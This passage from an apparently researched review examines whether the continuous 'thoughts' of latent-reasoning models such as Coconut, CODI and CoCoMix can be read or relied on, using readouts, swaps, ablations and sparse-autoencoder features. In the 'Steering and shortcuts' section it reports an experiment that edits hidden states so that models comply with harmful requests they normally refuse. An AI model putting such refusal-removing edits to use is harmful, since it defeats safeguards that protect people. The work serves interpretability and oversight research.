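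The method succeeded much less often when the model's answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut with GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a missing trace could serve as a warning of a wrong answer. The lower success rate also means the readout is least complete when an observer would most like to know what happened. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model lowered its success rates by up to 49 points, while CODI's changed by no more than 8.

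Passing these checks shows that a number in a thought changes with the numbers in the question, but not that the model goes on to use it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that neither of their methods proves such use.

### Do thoughts resemble written steps?

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other readout studies. They make the stronger claim that the thoughts are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process".

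One study compared a model's continuous thoughts with the hidden states at the end of each written step in an ordinary chain of thought, using 1,000 problems from the GSM8k training set. It averaged neighbouring thoughts to get one vector per step, using a rule of thumb to decide which thoughts belonged to which step. The overall arrangement of these vectors resembled that of the written steps' hidden states. A linear map could convert each step's averaged thoughts into something close to the written step's hidden state. When the averaged thoughts were put through the output layer, the most likely token matched the written step 38% of the time.

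The linear map is the hardest of these results to interpret. Without the map, the thoughts and the written steps occupied separate regions. Training the map raised their cosine similarity by 0.61. A thousand problems contain perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and a linear map between vectors of 4,096 numbers (the width of the 8-billion-parameter models) can match about that many pairs exactly, even if the pairs are unrelated. The result would mean more if the map also worked on problems it was not trained on, but Chang and colleagues do not mention setting any aside to test this.

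High similarity could also come from features that all the written steps share. Hidden states at the ends of equations are probably alike in many respects, whatever the numbers are, so a map could score well by always producing a typical end-of-equation vector that contains little about the particular problem. Comparing each mapped thought with steps from other problems would show how much of the similarity is specific to its own problem. The map's output is itself a hidden state, so an observer would still need the output layer to get words from it.

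The 38% is easier to interpret. It is far above what picking tokens at random would give, but that is a weak baseline because the written steps consist largely of a few common digits and symbols. The most likely token is still wrong for more than three in five steps. This is consistent with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that relevant numbers are often in the top ten but have to be searched for. Chang and colleagues also edited thoughts and measured the effect on the answer, which bears more directly on the word "faithful".

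### Beyond short arithmetic

Grade-school arithmetic suits these readouts unusually well. Most of its intermediate results are short numbers, which often fit into one token. There are only four operators, so a search can try all of them. The question contains most of the numbers, and an experimenter can change one and calculate what should happen. Dilgren and Wiegreffe list most of these properties as requirements of their second method. They note that it would struggle with logic problems, where many steps might have the same result, such as "true".

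The made-up category names in ProsQA take several tokens each, so vocabulary projection can at best show the beginning of a name like "lempus". This is one reason the evidence on ProsQA comes from making the model write. Chang and colleagues tested their edits on common-sense questions too, but they compared thoughts with written steps only in mathematics. Nobody has shown that one can read a continuous thought about a common-sense question, such as why a hungry person would go fishing.

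More steps cause difficulties even with small whole numbers. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained CODI on a task that applies a formula repeatedly, so each problem has exactly one valid sequence of results. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the thoughts contained the intermediate results of short sequences but lacked the middle results of longer ones. The model also calculated the last step at the answer, after the thoughts had ended.

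How the models were trained may matter more than the task. They all learned from written solutions, and most started from a language model that already associated particular directions with words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining, with less written reasoning to imitate.

### The same patterns without continuous thoughts

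*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) repeats both kinds of readout on control models. The most useful control is trained in the same stages as Coconut, but its inputs at the thought positions are learned vectors that are the same for every problem. No information passes from one thought to the next through the input, although the layers can still use the question and earlier positions.

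On arithmetic, this control's token lists contained intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although it solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. A model trained on ordinary written reasoning, without continuous thoughts, showed some of the same step-by-step pattern. In every model, the match between a thought's position and the corresponding step got much worse for later steps. Finding "36" at a thought position is therefore good evidence that the model calculated 36, but not that it fed 36 back to itself in a chain.

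The ProsQA pattern did not depend on feedback either. Coconut's probability for categories on the way to the answer rose from the first thought to the second, as Hao and colleagues had reported, and so did that of the control with fixed inputs. In a Coconut model trained with 30% of its examples drawn from other stages, the probability was high after the first thought and lower after the second. Hao and colleagues had used the same proportion for the model they analyzed, so that it would not forget how to write steps. The rise from 0.33 for "lempus" to 0.87 for "rorpus" may therefore reflect how a particular model learned to continue in words more than what continuous thoughts generally contain.

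## Do a model's answers depend on its continuous thoughts?

A number can appear in a continuous thought without affecting the answer, because the model may compute the number again from the question. To find out whether the answer depends on the thought, an experimenter has to change the thought and let the model continue.

### Ways to interfere with a thought

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it can show | What can mislead |
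|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Trains a second model in the same way, with identical tokens in place of the thoughts | Whether feeding thoughts back improves accuracy | The two models may solve the task differently |
| Remove | Skips the thoughts in a trained model | Whether the model can answer without them | The shorter input is unfamiliar to the model |
| Replace | Inserts noise, zeros or an average thought | Whether the content of the thoughts matters | Some replacements break the model outright |
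| Swap | Inserts the thoughts from another problem | Whether the answer follows the thoughts or the question | The two never disagree in training |
| Project | Removes or enlarges the part of a thought that lies along chosen directions | Which part of the vector matters | Large changes produce vectors the model would never produce itself |

Almost any disturbance to a continuous thought will change the answer if it is large enough, so a changed answer is weak evidence of dependence without a comparison, such as a random change of the same size. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because neural networks often have several routes to the same output, and one may take over when an experimenter blocks another.

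### Pause tokens in place of thoughts

Hao and colleagues ran the retraining test by training a version of Coconut in the same stages, but with identical "pause" tokens in place of the continuous thoughts. The layers still compute at those positions, but the top layer's output is not passed back to the bottom layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
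|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens, no stages | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Stages, but nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Stages, with pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |

Feeding the thoughts back raises the score by 10 points on GSM8k but by only 0.4 on ProsQA, which is less than the reported uncertainty of the pause-token score (0.8). Nearly all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA comes from removing the written steps in stages, which raises the score from 76.7% to 95.5% without any continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on their logic puzzles.

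The pause-token model does about as well as Coconut on ProsQA, even though it can't pass candidate categories from one thought to the next. This undermines the search interpretation of Coconut's high score, in which each thought holds several candidates and the next thought follows them further. Aswal and colleagues also found the same apparent search pattern in the pause-token model. That model may still search in some sense, because twelve layers could be enough to follow several short paths through the facts in the question, but such a search would take place inside the layers and wouldn't need the fed-back vectors.

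ProsQA may be too easy to need continuous thoughts. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model without continuous thoughts reached only 49.0% on a puzzle about random trees, even though its training problems got harder in stages. That curriculum differs from Coconut's, but the result suggests staged training does not solve every graph puzzle.

The retraining test also does not show how Coconut itself solves ProsQA. Coconut could rely on its thoughts while the pause-token model uses a different method.

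### Taking the thoughts out of a trained model

To test this, Aswal and colleagues trained several models and then skipped the models' continuous thoughts at test time. The table shows accuracy with and without them. "Mixed stages" is the Coconut variant trained partly on examples from other stages.

| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
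| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 | 44.6 → 23.5 |

On ProsQA, Coconut does as well without its continuous thoughts as with them. The Llama models all scored above 99% on this task, and removing their thoughts also made no difference. So the model can get the answer without whatever search its thoughts appear to show.

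On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut on GPT-2 loses 28 points and CODI loses 16 when the thoughts are removed. But on Llama, the pause-token model loses 23 points, more than Coconut, even though its pause tokens contain no information about the problem. A drop after removal can therefore come from losing the content of the thoughts, from losing positions where the layers do some of their computation, or from an unfamiliar input format.

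Removing the continuous thoughts raised the mixed-stage GPT-2 model's score to 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained on ordinary written reasoning. The mixed-stage model probably wrote out its reasoning steps instead, because its training had continued to include written steps.

Causal tracing gets closer to the content. Suppose the baker's problem has the answer 16 and a second problem has the answer 50. The experimenter runs the model on the baker's problem and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the second problem and inserts the saved states at the thought positions. The question now points to 50 and the thoughts to 16. Aswal and colleagues measured how far this moved the output back towards that of the first problem:

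recovery = 1 − KL(with inserted states) / KL(without inserted states)

KL measures how much the model's token probabilities differ from those on the first problem. A recovery of 1 means the inserted states fully restored the original output, and 0 means they had no effect.

On ProsQA, inserting activations at the thought positions restored almost none of the original output, while inserting them at the question positions restored much of it. On arithmetic with GPT-2, inserting all the thoughts together restored the output better than any other insertion for both Coconut and CODI, even though the question came from a different problem. This result is the best evidence in these studies that continuous thoughts carry information about a particular problem and that the answer depends on it. Inserting one thought at a time had only a small effect. In the Llama versions, CODI's thoughts still had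 a strong effect, but Coconut's had almost none.

### Influence in a few directions

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the part of a thought that affects the answer. For each thought position, they computed the gradient of the loss on the correct answer, which is the direction in which a small change to the thought changes that loss most. Across many problems, the gradients lay mostly along a limited set of shared directions. For Coconut, about 12 of 768 directions accounted for 95% of the gradients' energy on ProsQA, and about 127 did on arithmetic.

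If the columns of a matrix *B* are these directions, *BB*ᵀ*h* is the part of the thought *h* that lies along them. The experiment rescales that part by a factor α:

*h* → *h* + (α − 1) *BB*ᵀ*h*

Setting α to 0 removes a direction, and values above 1 enlarge it. On arithmetic, removing the influential directions lowered accuracy in every GPT-2 model, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. On ProsQA, removal had no effect. Enlarging the influential directions by a large factor did change answers, and for Coconut it changed them much more often than enlarging random directions did.

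Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, and that changing a thought can affect a model's answer even if the model can answer without it. For Coconut on ProsQA, the comparison with random directions is stronger than it looks, because the influential part makes up only 2.6% of a thought's length, whereas 12 random directions would contain about √(12/768) ≈ 12.5% of it. The random edit therefore moved the thought about five times as far but had less effect. However, at α = 100, the largest value they tried, the enlarged part is 2.6 times as long as the whole original thought. The model would never produce such a vector, so the result shows that the thoughts could steer the answer, but not that they normally do.

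Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA also barely change from one to the next. When Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each thought from the earlier ones, no fitted formula did meaningfully better than copying the previous thought. A search that moves one level deeper with each thought should produce larger changes, although the researchers did find some movement within the influential directions. On arithmetic, the thoughts of both Coconut and CODI changed much more.

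In Llama, Coconut's arithmetic thoughts were nearly static, but removing them lowered the score by 21 points. A lack of movement was therefore not a reliable sign that the model wasn't using its thoughts.

### Thoughts from another problem

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested four larger models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on the logic puzzles in ProntoQA, once with written reasoning and once with five continuous thoughts. Then they gave the models multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and swapped the reasoning between questions.

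| Model | Written: accuracy | Written: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

Replacing the models' written reasoning with another question's made them get far fewer answers right, but replacing their continuous thoughts in the same way lowered accuracy only slightly on average, if at all. Swapping the thoughts still changed up to 23% of the answers, so they had some effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous thoughts act as placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning.

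This test does not support so broad a conclusion. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles but were tested on questions about law, medicine or history. A 7-billion-parameter model can answer many of these from memory, which leaves little for continuous thoughts to contribute. Written reasoning about another question may also mention a particular option, which the model can copy, so part of the contrast between written reasoning and continuous thoughts may come from how easily a model follows text.

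Chang and colleagues did a similar swap with models trained and tested on the same kind of mathematics problems. Transplanting all the thoughts from one problem to another changed 2.5% of the answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. They nevertheless describe this as successful "plan transfer", because 48.3% of the transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30% for written reasoning. They don't define this percentage precisely, but if it counts how often the probability of the other answer went up, 48.3% is about what chance would give. The 2.5% is easier to interpret and agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues.

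### Steering and shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer their models by editing the hidden states in their reasoning. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a hidden state whether a request was harmful, then made the smallest edit to the state that changed the classifier's prediction. If the edit worked, the model would comply with a request it normally refuses. GPT-4o judged the results for 420 requests.

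| Model | Editing written reasoning | Editing continuous thoughts | Editing all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% |

When the test was repeated with a cheerful personality as the target, edits to Llama 3's written reasoning raised the share of cheerful answers from 26% to 100%, while edits to its continuous thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75%.

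The contrast is large in both Llama models but small in Qwen on harmful requests. It comes partly from the design, since there are only five continuous thoughts to edit, while a written chain usually has dozens of tokens, and each edited token can change the text that follows. ProntoQA also doesn't teach a model to store harmfulness or cheerfulness in its thoughts. The results show that editing these thoughts is a poor way to control tone and refusals, which matters for safety, but they provide little evidence about whether the thoughts hold logical steps.

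In the other half of the study, Zhang and colleagues looked at shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to predict the answer. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on exam questions where option C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on balanced data. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they added a background passage about the correct answer to each training question. The model then scored nearly 100% when the test passage favoured the correct answer, 13% with no passage, and nearly 0% when the passage favoured a wrong one. A model trained without these passages scored a little above 60% in all three cases.

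These failures are striking, but Zhang and colleagues trained only Coconut models in this part. A model with ordinary written reasoning, or with none, might well learn the same shortcuts from such skewed data. They note that errors due to the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But by then the model had also been trained on the misleading data twice. A control that used written reasoning in both rounds would show whether the increase came from the continuous thoughts or the extra training.

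### Noise, averages and zeros in chess

A chess experiment tests the content of the thoughts on the task the model learned to use them for. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to explain a position in five sections and choose a move. Kshirsagar used Coconut's method to replace the first two sections, on king safety and checks, with four continuous thoughts. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded legal and strong moves, then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. The model still played weakly, finding the best move only about 9% of the time.

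Kshirsagar interfered with the thoughts in five ways, before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of legal moves, and its last column shows the share of outputs that contained a usable move. After reinforcement learning, the unchanged model scores 58% here instead of 61%, which Kshirsagar attributes to small numerical differences between runs.

| Content of the four thoughts | Before, 100 boards | After, 100 boards | After, 1,000 boards | Usable output, 1,000 boards |
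|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 | 100 |
| One average vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 | 100 |
| Random noise of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 | 100 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 | 83.3 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 | 19.0 |

The model plays about as well when random noise replaces its continuous thoughts, and the difference is not statistically significant even with 1,000 boards. Removing the thoughts lowers performance by 2 points, which is statistically significant but small.

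The last column suggests that zeros and padding tokens mainly stopped the model from producing well-formed output. With zeros, only 19% of outputs contained a usable move, but 59% of those moves were legal (11.3 out of 19.0), about the same as for the undisturbed model. With padding tokens, 55% of the usable moves were legal. The usable outputs may come from easier boards, but there is no sign that the model lost knowledge about the position. An experimenter who had tried only zeros might have taken the collapse as evidence that the thoughts were essential.

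The thoughts were also almost the same whatever the position. Vectors for different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, both before and after reinforcement learning. A readout recovered the relevant piece 94% of the time from ordinary written chess reasoning but produced nothing coherent from the thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts improved the model's weights and that the model doesn't use the thoughts when it plays. Hao and colleagues' pause-token result on ProsQA supports a similar conclusion, since most of the benefit there came from the training stages.

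The experiment is limited because the model still writes the other three sections of its explanation before choosing a move, and it may do whatever reasoning it needs there. Kshirsagar tried replacing a third section, but the share of legal moves fell to 19% and training stopped. All the results also come from a single training run in one domain.

Kshirsagar compares these results with a 2026 study of Switch, a model that moves between written and continuous reasoning on mathematics problems. Replacing the continuous thoughts with zeros lowered Switch's accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the continuous steps lowered it by 19 points, and using random vectors lowered it by 9.5 points. The three changes rank in the same order as in chess, but random vectors lowered accuracy noticeably here, which suggests that the content of the thoughts matters more in mathematics. However, the test used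 only problems that Switch had solved with the help of continuous steps. Accuracy could only fall from 100%, so any disturbance that changed answers at random would have caused some of the loss.

### Moving thoughts to improve the answers

Chang and colleagues are the most optimistic about continuous thoughts. Accuracy went up when they edited the thoughts of Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in ways suggested by their probing results. One edit rotates the average of two thoughts towards the hidden state that their linear map predicts for the corresponding written step. Another rotates an early thought towards a thought from a similar solved problem. A third moves a thought along the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely. They also tried pulling hidden states towards token embeddings, and lowering an "energy" score trained to fall as the model approaches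 its answer.

Across three mathematics benchmarks and one common-sense benchmark, every edit improved every model's accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, which rose from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8k, or about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. A single gain of this size could easily be chance, but chance alone would not make all 120 comparisons positive. The comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same models and questions, but the consistent gains still need an explanation.

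It is unclear whether the gains come from what the directions mean. The five edits have very different rationales but produce similar gains, so perhaps almost any small adjustment would help. Chang and colleagues report no edits of the same size in random directions, which would have tested this. They also say they chose the edit strengths on a separate validation set, but the scores in their tuning table are identical to the reported test scores, so the Qwen3-8B results on GSM8k may be slightly inflated.

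Another problem with using the gradient edit as evidence of reasoning is that it directly targets the correct answer, which the experimenter has to supply. The edit changed 24.1% of answers in a separate test, which shows that a thought can carry information to the answer if someone puts it there. Editing a pause token would probably work too, since gradients can find an effective change to almost any input.

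Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers in these models, so most of the answers did not depend on the thoughts. Keeping the first thought and removing the rest changed 8.7%. This difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for the claim that early thoughts are "critical causal hubs".

### Task, size and training

The studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Chang and colleagues call the thoughts faithful and Zhang and colleagues call them placeholders, but both found that replacing them with thoughts from another problem leaves most answers unchanged. The large effects are on arithmetic problems, mostly in small models.

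How much a model's answers depend on its continuous thoughts clearly varies with the task. With the same base model and method, removing Coconut's thoughts lowered its score by 28 points on arithmetic but barely changed it on ProsQA. Arithmetic steps depend on each other, and GPT-2 may not have enough layers to do several of them in one pass. It seems to have enough to solve a ProsQA puzzle that way.

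The training schedule matters at least as much. On the same arithmetic problems, removing the thoughts made ordinary Coconut 28 points worse and the mixed-stage version 8 points better. Claims about what Coconut's thoughts do should therefore specify the training schedule.

The effect of model size is harder to determine. A larger model can probably do more in a single pass, which would explain why the 3- to 8-billion-parameter models changed so few answers without their thoughts. But Coconut and CODI both lost 21 points on arithmetic with Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times the size of GPT-2. The studies of models with 3 billion parameters or more used different tasks and had no pause-token control, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the task.

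### Can a reading explain the answer?

Reading Coconut's continuous thoughts on ProsQA cannot explain its answers. An observer may see probability move from "lempus" to "rorpus", but the model answers correctly just as often without those thoughts. Reading the chess thoughts doesn't explain the answers either, since random noise can replace them.

Arithmetic in GPT-2 is a better case, because the continuous thoughts together carry information about the problem and the answer depends on them. But the answer may not depend on the part of that information an observer can read. Aswal and colleagues found which directions influence the answer but did not identify what those directions represent, so it is unknown whether they include the one that makes "36" appear in a token list.

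In Llama, Coconut's arithmetic thoughts reveal almost nothing useful when decoded, but accuracy depends heavily on them. They decode to answer markers and then to the same few numbers repeatedly, yet without them accuracy falls from 33.2% to 12.1%. The order of the thoughts may also be misleading. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) intervened on Coconut and CODI one step at a time and found that influence can skip steps instead of passing from each thought to the next.

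An experimenter could test a particular reading with the kind of single-number edit suggested for the LCM. They would add the embedding of "38" to the thought, subtract the embedding of "36", and check that the token list now shows 38. If the answer to the baker problem then changed from 16 to 18, they could reasonably say that the model had used the 36 in that thought.

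## What do CoCoMix's labelled features show, and what do they leave out?

A CoCoMix model produces a list of features at every token as part of its normal computation, whereas an observer has to search Coconut's continuous thoughts for readable content. Each feature is identified only by a number, such as 23843, until someone works out what it responds to and labels it, so the list is only as informative as its labels. It also leaves out any computation that doesn't go through the features.

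### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a hidden state

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning of its own. A common explanation is that a language model represents many more features than its hidden states have numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to find those directions. CoCoMix uses one that OpenAI trained on the smallest GPT-2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

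*s* = *E*(*h* − *b*)

*c* = TopK(*s*)

*ĥ* = *Dc* + *b*

The encoder *E* gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder *D* contains one direction per feature. The rebuilt hidden state *ĥ* is the sum of the *K* remaining features' directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a learned offset *b*. In the SAE that CoCoMix uses, the original hidden state *h* has 768 numbers, there are 32,768 features, and *K* is 32.

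Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared error of the rebuilt state. This loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that, with only 32 features available at a time, the SAE will rebuild the state best by learning directions for things that recur in text, such as dates or prices. People or another language model label the features afterwards.

### From GPT-2's features to an inserted vector

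CoCoMix trains a new model, the student, with the help of a finished one, the teacher. The teacher is the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It processes the same text as the student, and the SAE splits its hidden state at layer 6 of 12 into features. Tack and colleagues then estimate how much each feature *i* contributes to the teacher's prediction of the next token:

*a*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ · ∂ log *p*(next token) / ∂*c*ᵢ

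The derivative gives the change in the log-probability of the true next token for a small increase in the feature. (The paper prints this equation with −log *p*, which would give the highest scores to features that make the true token less likely. This is presumably a slip, since Tack and colleagues say they want the features that matter most for predicting that token.)

The four features with the highest influence become the student's targets. A linear layer *M* converts the student's own hidden state into a score for each of the 32,768 features, *z* = *Mh*, and the loss rewards high scores for the four targets, whose set is *I*:

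*L*(features) = −¼ Σ log softmax(*z*)ᵢ, summed over *i* in *I*

Next, the student keeps its highest scores and compresses them into a vector as wide as its hidden states:

*v* = *W* · TopK(*z*) + *b*′

Here *W* and *b*′ are learned. The parameter count in the paper implies that this TopK also keeps 32 features. The student inserts *v* directly after the token's hidden state, so its remaining layers process the sequence *h*₁, *v*₁, *h*₂, *v*₂ and so on. The total loss is the usual next-token loss plus 0.1 times the feature loss. After training, the student predicts the features without the teacher.

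A toy example with five features and made-up numbers shows the steps. The text is "After selling 20, the baker has", and the next token is "16". The teacher's hidden state is (2.0, 1.5, 0.4). Both TopK steps keep two features, and there are two targets instead of four.

| Feature | Direction | Teacher's score | Effect on log-probability | Influence | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
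| Baked goods | (0, 1, 0) | 1.50 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Remainders | (0, 0, 1) | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Months | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.5 |
| Websites | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.52 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −1.0 |

The SAE keeps "quantities" and "baked goods" and rebuilds the state as (2.0, 1.5, 0), losing the 0.4. But the targets are the two most influential features, "quantities" and "remainders". "Remainders" can be a target even though the SAE has set it to zero, because the influence formula uses the scores from before TopK. Tack and colleagues chose these scores deliberately, to include features that TopK removes.

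The student ranks "quantities" and "baked goods" highest. It gives the two targets, "quantities" and "remainders", probabilities of 0.46 and 0.15, for a loss of about 1.3, and training will raise the probability of "remainders". If the columns of *W* are (0.5, 0.2) for "quantities" and (0.1, −0.3) for "baked goods", and *b*′ is zero, the student inserts 2.2 × (0.5, 0.2) + 1.9 × (0.1, −0.3) = (1.29, −0.13).

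The features labelled "quantities, baked goods" at the word "has" are therefore the student model's estimate of what would help GPT-2 predict the next token. They need not describe the current word, and some of the targets were not active in GPT-2.

### Steering toward websites and dates

Tack and colleagues support their claim of interpretability by steering the model, or changing a feature's score and seeing how the generated text changes. In a CoCoMix model with 386 million parameters, they multiplied a feature's predicted score by constants between −10 and 10. For comparison, they also amplified the same feature in GPT-2's SAE. The prompts were "The best platform for buying tickets is the" and "Latent concept modeling is a".

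| Prompt | Amplified feature | CoCoMix | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | None | A "vernacular ticketing system" | An "iphone app" |
| Tickets | Site address | A website, Ticketmaster.com | A website, urchin-cheers.com |
| Tickets | Year/month | "by the end of the year", then broken phrases | A Facebook page, and a ticket for "a month or two" |
| Tickets | Dollar | A website, and a price of $25 | Several prices in dollars |
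| Tickets | Phone | Buying tickets with an iPhone | iPhones and smartphones |
| Modeling | None | A technique for modelling complex systems | A part of the design process |
| Modeling | Year/month | Helping a community "by the end of the year" | Months, and a "two-year-old" |
| Modeling | Phone | Data in a relational database | Android software |
| Modeling | Politics/law | White House policy | A law introduced in 2010 |
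| Modeling | Aggressive tone | "I'm not sure what is going on here" | A short rhetorical question |

The site-address and year/month features each produce the same kind of text in the student as the feature with the same number does in the teacher. This would be unlikely if the student had not learned what these features stand for in GPT-2.

Other examples are less convincing. The phone feature makes CoCoMix write about databases in response to the second prompt, and GPT-2 mentions an iPhone in response to the first prompt without steering. Neither output for "aggressive tone" is particularly aggressive.

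This evidence is qualitative. It covers six features out of 32,768, with one published output for each combination of model, prompt and feature. Tack and colleagues give no success rate, and they did not amplify random features for comparison. The published examples also show only increases in a feature's score. Like the enlarged directions in Coconut's thoughts, they show that a feature can influence the text when amplified enough, but not that it does so at its normal strength. Setting an active feature to zero would test that more directly. The range from −10 to 10 includes zero, but the paper shows no such output.

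### Prediction, insertion and ignored features

To test separately whether the student benefits from the inserted vectors, Tack and colleagues trained versions of their smallest model (69 million parameters) without parts of the method.

Training the model to predict features, without inserting any vectors, modestly lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. This gain must come from how the extra task changes the model's ordinary hidden states. Inserting the vectors as well improved the model further, but inserting them without the feature-prediction loss had little effect. CoCoMix also did better than a model with a learned pause token in place of each inserted vector, so the benefit does not come only from computing at twice as many positions.

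The student did worse when its target was GPT-2's full hidden state instead of the features. Tack and colleagues suspect that the full state includes noise that the SAE filters out. Choosing the target features by influence instead of by activation improved training efficiency by 17.5%.

These comparisons are good evidence that the inserted vectors help on average. For Coconut on logic puzzles, the same kind of comparison showed almost no benefit from the fed-back vectors. But each CoCoMix comparison is between separately trained models, and Tack and colleagues report no test that removed or replaced the inserted vectors in a model after training. An average benefit also doesn't show how much the student relies on each feature. It might rely heavily on a few hundred and very little on the rest.

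The compression weights show which features have little effect on the inserted vector. A feature affects the vector through its column of *W*, so if the numbers in that column are all close to zero, the vector stays nearly the same whatever the feature's score. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the columns (about 1,900 features) had a length below 0.01. Tack and colleagues think the student learned to ignore features that weren't useful.

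An observer would still see these 1,900 features in the list, and they would look as important as any others. Anyone with the model can easily filter them out by measuring the lengths of their columns. A longer column is weaker evidence that a feature matters, because it shows only that the feature changes the inserted vector. Whether the later layers respond to that change is an open question.

### One channel of two

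The student computes the inserted vector from 32 scores by a fixed formula, so an observer who records those scores can reconstruct the vector exactly, without a decoder. The vector contains only the 32 features and their strengths, whereas a SONAR vector can contain information that its decoded sentence omits.

The meaning of the features is less certain. Training gives the student four targets at each token, but the student inserts 32 features, so at least 28 of them were not targets at that position. The features' scores also affect the next-token loss through the inserted vector, and this loss has ten times the weight of the feature loss. The student could therefore learn to use the "websites" feature for something unrelated to websites, as long as it rarely did so where the feature loss would penalise it. The steering examples suggest that this hasn't happened to the site-address feature.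 Tack and colleagues don't report how often the student's predicted features match the teacher's, which would show how common this is.

The ordinary hidden states have no labels, and they continue through the rest of the model alongside the inserted vectors. The student computes each vector from the hidden state at the same token, so the vector contains no information that this state lacks. Later layers can get the same information from the hidden state, along with everything else in it, so the model might still subtract correctly if an experimenter deleted the "remainders" feature from the list.

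The labels also come from an early stage of the computation. In the two larger CoCoMix models, the student predicts features at layer 6 of 24. The remaining 18 layers can use the features, combine them with other information or override them, and an observer sees none of this until the model outputs its next token.

The feature list is also limited to what the teacher model learned. The largest student has 1.38 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as the GPT-2 model that supplies the features. If the student learns a distinction that GPT-2 didn't, the list has no feature for it, but the distinction can still affect the output through the ordinary hidden states. With the same teacher, the list would cover a smaller share of a large CoCoMix model's knowledge than of a small one's.

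A larger teacher would raise this limit but would need a new SAE and new labels. Tack and colleagues suggest that future models could learn their concepts during pretraining, without a teacher. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) takes a step in that direction with ConceptLM, which predicts entries in a learned codebook instead of SAE features. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks after further training with this method, compared with 47.5 after ordinary training on the same data. Such a codebook is not tied to a small teacher's features, but its entries lack the labels that people have worked out for an existing SAE.

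Finally, a list of active features doesn't show the steps of the model's reasoning. An observer who sees the labels "quantities" and "remainders" can't tell which quantity the model subtracted from which, or whether it subtracted at all. Labels at successive tokens follow the order of the words the model writes, so their order adds little to what the text already shows. At most, an observer could use the labels to annotate a written chain of thought.

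### How features get their labels

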